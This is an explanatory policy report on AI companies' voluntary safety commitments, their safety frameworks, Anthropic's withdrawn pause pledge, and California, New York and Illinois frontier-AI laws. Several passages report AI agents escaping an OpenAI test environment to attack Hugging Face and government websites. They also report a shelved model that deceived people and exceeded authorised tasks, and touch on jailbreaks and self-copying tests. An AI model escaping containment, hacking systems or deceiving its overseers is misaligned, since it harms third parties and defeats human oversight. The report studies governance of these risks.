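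### The eight promises of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024 after launching its own AI features. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, describe the eight things these 16 companies promised to do:

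1. Have both staff and outsiders "red-team" their models, which means trying to make them do harm, for example by helping with weapons or hacking.
2. Share information about dangers with governments and with each other.
3. Protect unreleased model weights, the trained parameters that make up a model, from thieves and disloyal employees.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report vulnerabilities.
5. Develop ways to identify AI-generated sound and images.
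6. Publish what their models can and can't do, along with the results of safety tests.
7. Research risks to society, including bias and loss of privacy.
8. Apply AI to large problems such as cancer and climate change, and help students, workers and citizens to understand it.

The first seven companies made these promises only for models more powerful than any then available, including GPT-4, so a developer that stayed behind the leaders would not have had to do anything. When the White House added eight more companies in September 2023, it changed the threshold to models more powerful than the company's own best, which also covered the smaller firms' next models.

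The clause about regulation didn't oblige anyone to write a law, and it left open which laws would end the commitments. For example, a statute on safety testing wouldn't obviously release a company from its promise to label AI-generated images. A few months later, President Biden's executive order on AI imposed some binding requirements, but his successor rescinded it. The voluntary commitments outlasted the order because nobody withdrew them.

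### What the companies could show

Wang and colleagues broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions using the commitments' own wording, such as whether the company has a programme for detecting insider threats and whether it shares information with governments. They then looked for evidence published by each company by the end of 2024, partly with an AI search tool. They gave a yes only where the company's own documents showed that it had done what it promised, and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis.

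The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83% and Apple lowest with 13%, which is 25 and 4 of the 30 questions if every question counts equally. But Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off, so it had much less time to produce anything.

The six highest scores went to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Each scored at least 60%, so the other ten must have averaged below 50%. The six were also the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and all of them had signed in the first round. It is hard to tell which of these facts, if any, affected the scores. Large AI companies publish a lot anyway, and forum membership probably earned some points directly, since two of the questions are about a forum for sharing information.

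The companies scored worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17% (8 yeses out of a possible 48), and 11 of the 16 got none. Weight security matters because someone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. However, this result tells us the least about what companies actually do, because describing defences in public can help attackers, which gives a careful company a reason to keep quiet. Some of the 16 also barely develop models and had few weights to protect.

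The same problem affects most of the scores, though less severely. Only the sixth commitment was a promise to publish anything, so a company could have kept the other seven in full and still scored zero on them.

A finding that a company kept a commitment can also be misleading. A year after the 2023 commitments, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that Google, Microsoft and Meta all paid outsiders for finding flaws, but excluded jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assessed the companies' safety work, thought the commitment was worded so vaguely that a programme with large gaps arguably complied. Microsoft and Meta also didn't appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, which the commitments specifically mentioned. Meta replied that it tested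 for autonomous hacking, which could be an early sign that a model can copy itself.

The most serious allegation was about OpenAI, the company with the best score. A whistleblower told the Washington Post that OpenAI had planned the launch party for its GPT-4o model before knowing whether the model was safe to launch, and the newspaper reported that the company had rushed through its internal testing in a week. Under Wang and colleagues' method, an allegation like this couldn't lower a company's score. The method is fair in that it treats all companies alike, but it rewards good documentation more reliably than good testing.

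It is even harder to tell what the commitments changed. The automated search covered what each company had done since the start of 2023, so something a company did that spring could count towards a promise it made in July. Unlike King and Lenox in their study of Responsible Care, Wang and colleagues had no earlier scores and no companies outside the commitments to compare with. A good comparison group would have been hard to find, because nearly every leading American developer had signed. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making such promises, partly to show what they did differently as a result.

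The FDA never needed this kind of cooperation from can makers, because anyone with a can and a laboratory could test the seam. AI companies do their safety testing internally before a product goes on sale, and the testing leaves nothing in the product for a customer to examine. A model's behavior is not a reliable guide to how much testing it had. Checking for labels on AI-generated images is most like testing a can seam, since an outsider can generate an image and look for the label, but labeling was a small part of what the companies promised.

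### Attacks that began as tests

The red-teaming commitments were meant to make products safe before public release, but the harm in the summer of 2026 came from models that companies had not yet released.

In July, hundreds of AI agents escaped from an OpenAI test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). MacCarthy and Beier's *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (2026) also blames badly designed experiments for attacks on government websites in Australia and the United States, and cites a report that the companies were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which experiments had gone wrong.

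A promise to test models before release doesn't prevent damage caused by the testing itself. The 2023 commitments listed hacking among the dangers to test for, but on the assumption that it would come from customers.

By September, one company's accident had become a problem for the whole AI industry, much as Bhopal had for chemical makers, though the harm was far smaller. An Anthropic researcher resigned early that month, saying that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey published on 22 September, six weeks before the midterm elections, three-quarters of Americans thought AI companies had not done enough to prevent major damage. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that several developers were themselves calling for a slower pace, most prominently Dario Amodei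 of Anthropic.

### The Joint Commitment

On 29 September 2026, after a meeting with President Trump, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed a one-page Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. All but xAI had also signed the 2023 commitments. Microsoft and Amazon, which signed in the first round in 2023, did not sign the 2026 commitment.

The four points cover internal controls and outside checks. The signatories promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, meaning how far a model does what its developers intend, and to give the responsible staff enough authority to keep models from hacking or getting into systems they shouldn't. For outside checks, they agreed to independent assessments and to an independent board committee that would review internal reports on how the controls were working.

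The 2026 commitments address the summer's incidents more directly than the 2023 commitments did, because the controls apply to a model before anyone decides to release it. Outside auditing also goes further than outside red-teaming, at least in principle, since an auditor can examine the company as well as the model. But the signatories did not specify how the controls should work, what an auditor must be able to see, or what happens if a company ignores the commitments.

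Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and, according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, "almost like a constitution". The comparison is odd because courts enforce constitutions. He answered "Because they're outstanding people" when a reporter asked why anyone should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves.

He did name the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with people who misuse AI. Duball noticed that he left out the Federal Trade Commission. The omission may matter because the commission can act against companies that deceive their customers, which might include a company that advertises independent audits and then skips them. This is probably the easiest way for a voluntary promise to gain some legal force without a new law, but it depends on the commission choosing to bring a case.

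The link to legislation was also weaker than in 2023. The earlier signatories had written as if regulation was coming. The 2026 signatories wrote only that turning the steps into law "may make sense" at some point, as quoted in Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the agreement a start, but the vice president said the administration preferred to work with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

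This fits Lyon's view that government-sponsored voluntary programmes tend to appear when stronger measures can't pass. In 2026 the president opposed federal legislation and Congress was deadlocked, so a pledge was about the most the White House could offer.

Politicians could also cite the pledge instead of promising a law. Outside the White House that day, House Speaker Mike Johnson declined to commit to any legislation and instead praised the industry's "statement of principles". Maxwell and colleagues would expect a voluntary programme to work this way, by making a law seem less urgent.

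It is less clear that the companies wanted that result. In November, *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) examined recent statements by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI and found a series of "urgent" calls for regulation. Four of those five had just signed the pact. The companies offered various proposals but few clear rules, so a company could sincerely want a law and still dislike any particular bill. Some competitors objected to the calls, including Cohere, a smaller developer that had signed the 2023 commitments. As Salop and Scheffman's model suggests, a small firm has good reason to worry about rules that its largest rivals help write.

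### Would auditors make the difference?

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, saw the pact as in many ways a positive step and a path towards a standard for self-regulation, although it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered (Londono, 2026, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*).

Supporters of voluntary commitments usually argue that they are quicker than laws and easier to change. Several people told Transformer in 2024 that the White House commitments let policymakers see a prototype of a policy before making it compulsory. Wang and colleagues, who criticize how the 2023 commitments turned out, accept that voluntary schemes let companies try different methods and aim for more than minimizing legal risk.

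This argument is stronger for AI than it was for cans. By the time the FDA banned lead solder, manufacturers already knew how to make cans without it. Nobody yet knows a dependable way to make a powerful model do only what its developers intend, so a detailed rule could easily require the wrong thing. A law that copied the 2023 commitments would have done little about models escaping during tests. Johnson made a similar point when he said that technological progress had made an earlier House report on AI obsolete. But Congress can leave the technical details to an agency with the power to set standards and revise them.

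Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Critics think the companies' incentives are the main problem. Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether companies heading for the largest share offerings in history would regulate themselves at the expense of their share price. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the danger.

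David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, replied that security laws would punish negligent companies. Safety advocates pointed out that those laws apply only after the damage is done. Even then, it is uncertain how well they apply, which makes them a weak substitute for a new law. A class action over the Hugging Face attack accuses OpenAI of breaking a California law on computer access, and the plaintiffs argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence. Anthropic told investors in the prospectus for its share offering that it wasn't clear which laws might cover harm done by its chatbots.

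Outside certification of management systems under Responsible Care had no discernible effect on emissions, which suggests some caution about the auditors. The AI companies' promises are also largely about systems: controls, reports and a committee to read them. Senator Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, suggested building on the pact with a certification like the international standards for quality management, but such a certification could easily have the same weakness. An AI auditor would do more good by trying to get a model out of its test environment than by confirming that the company has a policy to prevent escapes.

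Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, welcomed independent auditors but wanted them to report to a federal agency instead of the company's leaders. The US nuclear industry's inspection body had a similar link to the federal regulator.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were already discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before release. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) traces the idea to a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He modeled the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers and answers to a government regulator. It can fine brokers or bar them from the business. An AI body with the same powers would be much stronger than Responsible Care, which had never expelled a member when King and Lenox studied it. But it would probably need a law behind it,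 because otherwise a developer could leave whenever it disliked a result.

### One senator's objection

On the day of the pact, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a bill that would have made much of the pact compulsory. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected, which was enough to stop the bill. Roll Call and *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026) both report the exchange.

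Warner's Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act would set up an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department that could set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Frontier developers would have to adopt safety plans and give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release. They would also have to report safety and security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

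Cruz's objection doesn't show that the bill lacked a majority, because Warner had asked for unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if any senator objects. The bill was so new that it didn't have a number, and Warner can hardly have expected it to pass. Rand Paul alone had prevented a quick vote on the chemical security standards in the same way.

Cruz said he shared the concerns about AI safety, and he did not argue that promises were enough. He said he was working on his own bill on catastrophic risks with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and John Thune, the Republican majority leader. He thought Warner's version gave too much power to the board and the Commerce Department, and he wanted a role for independent judges. He also wanted any federal standards to deal with the "burgeoning patchwork" of state laws.

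### Federal bills and the states

Talks between Cruz and Klobuchar had already stalled. On the morning of the pact, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the senators had not agreed on a text and that the committee couldn't take up a bill before the election. Cruz said it would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the start of the new Congress.

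Two weeks earlier, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a fairly ambitious draft from Senate negotiators. The draft would have given AI companies a legal duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws.

Congress had already tried and failed to override state AI laws, and the Trump administration favoured overriding them. One national rule is simpler for developers than several state ones, but its effect on safety depends on what it requires. California and other states have begun to make some of the companies' voluntary practices compulsory, so a federal law that replaced the state rules with weaker ones would leave developers with fewer binding duties.

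The override is therefore the part of a federal bill most likely to win Republican support, since Cruz's party has less to gain from a bill without it. It also gives others a reason to oppose the bill. To support it, a senator who wants strict rules has to be confident that the federal law will be at least as strong as the state laws it displaces, and will stay that way.

Other Republicans were prepared to go further than a pledge. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Josh Hawley of Missouri, citing national security, called for mandatory testing before release, and that he and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, had been pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. Schatz wanted the Senate to return before the election if AI caused a catastrophe, and otherwise to take up the subject in the lame-duck session.

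By early December 2026, Congress had passed neither a frontier AI safety law nor a general override of state AI laws. Any bill still unfinished when the new Congress begins in January will have to be reintroduced. A bill that passed would also need Trump's signature or enough votes to overcome a veto, and Duball reported that he still opposed federal legislation at the time of the pact.

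## Company safety frameworks under competition

The Joint Commitment of September 2026 fitted on one page. Companies' own safety frameworks are much longer and describe what a developer will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones over the following months.

### Thresholds, tests and safeguards

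A framework consists mostly of if-then rules. The developer describes a capability that would make a model dangerous, such as significantly helping someone with a basic science education make a biological weapon. It then tests its models for that capability. If a model has it, the developer must add certain safeguards before releasing the model, and sometimes before training it further. The safeguards might be filters that block answers about weapons, or stronger security around the model's weights.

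OpenAI's framework has a "Critical" level for hacking, which a model reaches if it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI decided that its Astra model might be that capable and began monitoring all use of the model with tools. By 1 September, it had concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level and needed stronger safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

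A capability threshold is a description in words, and the developer decides whether its model fits, whereas the FDA's action levels for lead were numbers. Anthropic (2026) admitted that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't prove that the risk is high. Laboratory trials would be better evidence, but they take so long that more powerful models are available by the time the trials finish.

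Anthropic added the safeguards when in doubt. A company under more commercial pressure could have the same doubt and leave them out, and an outsider would have trouble proving it wrong.

### What companies promised in Seoul

In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They included firms from China, South Korea, France and the United Arab Emirates as well as the leading American developers. Four more companies joined later.

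Each company promised to set thresholds at which it would consider a risk intolerable, and to explain how it would keep its models below them. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't reduce the risk enough.

The promise to stop is hard to check because it applies only to a model whose risks the company itself considers intolerable. Each company chooses its own thresholds and faces no penalty for ignoring them. The promise to publish a framework is much easier to check, and 12 companies published or updated one in 2025.

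### The pause that Anthropic promised and withdrew

Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic would pause training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind their capabilities. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic grouped these measures into numbered AI Safety Levels. It defined levels 2 and 3 in detail but left level 4 and above largely blank until it knew more about the models that would need them.

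The arrangement worked while the safeguards were affordable. Anthropic activated its level 3 safeguards in May 2025, mainly to stop people with modest resources from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. It later judged that it had implemented them alone at a reasonable cost, and that it had built better filters because of the policy.

The higher levels looked much harder to meet. RAND, an American research institute, had said that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible", and that a company would probably need help from the national security agencies to achieve it. Anthropic could have defined level 4 loosely enough to pass, but it said this would undermine the spirit of the policy, and it instead rewrote the policy in February 2026.

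Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The requirement that a developer make a strong argument that its models won't cause a catastrophe is now one of the recommendations. Anthropic wrote of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It reasoned that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

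Anthropic also blamed politics. It had hoped that by the time models became this capable, governments would see the danger and help coordinate safeguards, but the federal government had made little progress on safety.

The gap between the two sets of measures is widest for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that any developer with such a model secure it against the best-resourced governments and against malicious insiders, including the developer's own chief executive. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its development work, systematic assessments of its models' behaviour, and published reports on all of this. Unlike the recommendation, this promise is mostly a list of activities rather than a result to achieve, a weakness it shares with Responsible Care's pollution code.

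### What Anthropic added

The new policy does require Anthropic to publish more. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists nonbinding goals on which the company will publicly grade itself. One goal was to build an automated system at least as good at getting past Anthropic's weapons filters as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic set a target of 1 January 2027 and announced that it had finished on 6 October 2026, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*.

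Anthropic must publish Risk Reports every three to six months, covering the dangers of its models, the safeguards, and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. If a major reason for going ahead is that rivals' models are already dangerous, the chief executive, the board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must all approve. The company must also explain publicly how it compares with its competitors and what it has done to press for regulation.

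Outside review of a report is compulsory only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version is too heavily redacted for readers to judge the conclusions. Reviewers see an almost complete version. They can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they are free to publish their disagreements.

The newest version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. No update has restored the pause. In April the company clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, as any company is. Later that month it gave the trust the power to demand an outside review and to veto the choice of reviewers. Version 3.4 slightly reduced openness inside the company by requiring Anthropic to show the complete Risk Report to at least 200 employees.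 Previously, all staff with regular clearance could see it.

Version 3.4 also redefined the threshold for automated research. Anthropic crosses it if AI capabilities advance, or if it expects them to advance, at twice the fastest sustained rate it has seen without much help from AI, and if automation is a plausible cause. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the rate, a year would bring two years' progress, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). A speed-up from AI that only offsets a slowdown elsewhere doesn't count.

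Four months later Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected of future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that a day earlier the company had published an assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, concluding with some uncertainty that the model did not meet it. Zinner notes that the two findings can both be true, but they leave it unclear whether outside review is now compulsory. The policy requires review when a report covers a model past the threshold, and Anthropic reached its finding by looking at the company's overall rate of progress.

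The 2025 policy had a similar threshold, for models that could dramatically accelerate AI development. Under that policy, the November finding would probably have required Anthropic to have much stricter safeguards ready or to stop. This would have been the first serious test of the pause commitment, which Anthropic had withdrawn less than nine months earlier.

Outsiders have reviewed the reports anyway. METR, an independent AI evaluator, examined Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) and concluded in November that the report understated how much the company's progress had accelerated. This correction is useful, but METR has no power to delay anything.

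### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic's appendix on competitors retains some of the company's promises to delay. Anthropic defines a "highly capable" model as one past the threshold for automated research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
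| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The table has no row for a close race against a careless rival, which is probably the most likely situation. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", so Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence that nobody else is close. The second promise lapses if even one competitor is careless. The appendix therefore doesn't require Anthropic to delay at all in a close race against a careless rival.

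OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safeguards in April 2025. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race*, the company may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar protections. It would have to confirm that the risks had really changed, disclose the adjustment, keep its safeguards more protective than others', and judge that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The last condition is easier to meet when the rival is more reckless, because OpenAI's relaxation then adds less to the total risk. The rival need not be American, so a single release by a Chinese developer might be enough to prompt an adjustment.

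The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework is looser. It says some safeguards have much less value to society unless the whole field adopts them, treats these as recommendations for the industry, and warns that Google's own adoption may depend on what others do. It doesn't specify an event that would trigger a change or require the company to announce a change.

OpenAI starts with a strict requirement and may lower it if a rival misbehaves, while Anthropic starts with a more modest one and will raise it if its rivals are careful or far behind. In a close race with one careless company, each of the three frameworks would let its developer use weaker safeguards than that developer thinks the industry needs.

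### Was it a broken promise?

Critics accused Anthropic of breaking its central safety promise, and they have a good case. The company had promised to stop if it couldn't make its models safe enough, then withdrew the promise when the next set of safeguards began to look too burdensome. Others also had reason to rely on the promise, because Anthropic had hoped its policy would encourage rivals to adopt similar ones and give governments a model for legislation. The new version is also hard to reconcile with the commitment Anthropic signed in Seoul not to develop a model with intolerable risks, which made no exception for careless competitors.

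In Anthropic's defence, it changed the policy openly and before the pause applied to any model. The old promise was also less absolute than both sides now suggest. A footnote in the October 2024 version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent measures and this put the world at serious risk, provided Anthropic admitted the danger and pressed the government to act. Pausing was still the default until February 2026. Since then, the policy has required a delay only if rivals act responsibly or lag far behind.

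In its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, an AI governance research institute, narrowly sided with Anthropic. It thought being honest about constraints was better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow in practice. But it worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and it noted that the new reports still depend largely on what Anthropic chooses to disclose.

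Anthropic's main argument, that a lone pause might not make the world safer, is stronger for misuse than for accidents. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon will look for whichever capable model has the weakest safeguards, so it makes little difference if the most careful developer stops. A lone pause does more to reduce the risk of an accident in a developer's own laboratory, such as OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five developers each have a 2% chance of causing a serious accident in a given year, independently of one another. The chance of at least one accident is 9.6%. If one developer stops and nobody follows, it falls to 7.8%, so the pause removes nearly a fifth of the risk.

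The effect of the pause then depends largely on how the other four react. If they gain customers and staff and rush enough to raise their own risk from 2% to 2.5% each, the total risk returns to 9.6%, its level without the pause. They might instead slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) accepts that being ahead accelerates the whole field, which implies that a leader who stops reduces some of the pressure on the others to rush. Nobody has good estimates of either effect, so Anthropic's claim that a lone pause could leave the world less safe is plausible but unproven.

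Amodei argues for staying in front because other companies copy a successful leader's safety practices. He says he asked new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's practices had persuaded them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that this is a poor tradeoff if the standard everyone copies is still "woefully inadequate", because the same competition also speeds up the race to build AI far beyond human abilities.

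### Companies that held back anyway

Developers have slowed down several times since the summer of 2026, at some cost. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reported great cost and delays to the company's research, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, Anthropic said at the time that it did not need to slow down. OpenAI therefore held back while at least one close rival carried on, which should be unlikely if the argument about lone pauses is right.

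In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with other developers, though agreement looked difficult, as Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Within days, Amodei published his own call for the industry to slow down.

Later that month OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model deceived people more and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

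This is the clearest case of a leading company giving up a release because of its own safety tests, but the sacrifice was smaller than it first appears. Customers don't want a model that deceives them and exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold it back. The company had just been through one very public accident and could hardly risk another. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so it went only weeks without a new flagship model.

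In the autumn, Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the security of its weights and its alignment work, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay. The company will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable.

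If the leading companies are three months apart, a six-week delay uses up nearly half of the leader's advantage. Anthropic could perhaps spare the time. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had observed in September that the company calling for a slower race was winning it. Even so, the delay suggests that withdrawing the pause commitment did not stop Anthropic from pausing. But Anthropic now decides when to pause and for how long, and outsiders cannot cite a promise if it decides not to.

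Amodei doesn't think such gestures are enough. He considers a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable" but wants legislation to set the pace. On the day he published his essay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared safety standards for the leading developers.

### Why canneries did not need a competitor clause

A can maker that had switched to welding had no reason to go back, so it could promise to stay off lead solder whatever its rivals did. Holding back an AI model is closer to the restraint in the earlier invented example, which costs a firm more each year once its rivals stop. A six-week delay does little harm to a developer that is a year ahead but great harm to one that is two months ahead. If rivals catch up during the first delay, the next one does more harm. Safeguards can also be expensive to run. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring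 uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. It has to pay for that computing power again with every training run, while a rival that skips the monitoring can spend the money on a better model.

Some safeguards are like a can maker's welding line in that most of the engineering cost comes up front. A good filter for questions about weapons is one example, and customers rarely notice it. When Anthropic rewrote its policy, it withdrew its promise to pause but promised to keep safeguards of this kind, its level 3 protections, at least as strong as before, whatever its competitors did.

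## Which voluntary AI practices have become law

Since 1 January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. All three build on what the leading companies were already doing, so they are the closest equivalent in AI to the ban on lead-soldered cans.

California's legislators acknowledged that SB 53 wrote voluntary practices into law. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), credits the major developers with having "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as an industry best practice. It adds that not all developers report enough to protect the public. New York's legislators used almost the same sentence in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which put the state's RAISE Act into its final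 form. *What They Are Saying*, a press release from the office of Senator Scott Wiener, SB 53's author, named Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies whose voluntary commitments the bill "codifies".

### The bill that asked for more

Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, had first tried to pass a much stronger law. His SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have required them to be able to shut a model down completely and, from 2026, to hire an outside auditor every year. The state could have sued them if a model did serious damage. Some companies had published safety frameworks by then, but none had offered to accept liability for what its models did.

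Technology companies fought SB 1047 hard, and eight of California's representatives in Congress took the unusual step of intervening, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected to its breadth and its failure to focus on risk, according to *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), a summary by the industry group CCIA. He then asked a group of experts what the state should do instead. They recommended transparency and protection for whistleblowers, and Wiener based SB 53 on their report. Wiener calls SB 1047 a liability law and SB 53 a transparency law, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*.

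The companies were much friendlier to the second bill. Anthropic endorsed it in September 2025 because it feared that competition would otherwise erode disclosure, and contrasted it with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. OpenAI and Google did not oppose it, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, but both stressed that federal law should override state rules. The United States Studies Centre describes OpenAI and Meta's position as soft support. Industry lobby groups stayed opposed, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argued that state AI laws might be unconstitutional.

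The bill won this support partly because it required so little. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that legislators weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry. The chemical makers' trade association similarly asked for a rule on BPA in baby bottles, which cost its members almost nothing. But AI companies, unlike the bottle makers, would have to keep publishing and testing for every new model, so the law could at least stop them from abandoning these practices.

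New York narrowed its requirements in the same way, but within a single bill. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, carried penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It would also have barred developers from releasing models they themselves judged to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, MultiState reported. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature rewrite it. She objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). By March 2026 New York had a law that closely matched California's, with penalties a tenth of those in the original bill and no rule against releasing a dangerous model.

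### What the three laws require

Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Its definitions are nearly identical to those in the other two states' laws. The last column of the table shows how far companies had already adopted each practice.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | Before the laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but framework and audit duties from January 2028 | – |
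| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those above $500 million in annual revenue | Same | Same | – |
| Publish a safety framework | Yes | Yes, "in detail" | Yes, from 2028 | Already common practice |
| Follow that framework | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 | Promised but patchy |
| Publish risk assessments with each new model | Summaries | Summaries | Summaries that software can read | Promised but patchy |
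| Tell the state about risks from internal use | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the company sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the state accepts | Every three months, or on a schedule the state accepts | New |
| Report serious incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Promised but patchy |
| Protect whistleblowers | Staff who handle safety-incident risks | No section on this | Same staff, plus any employee who reports a violation | New |
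| Independent audit | No | No | Every year, from 2028 | New |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | New |

All three laws also require a developer to alert the authorities within 24 hours if an incident puts lives in imminent danger.

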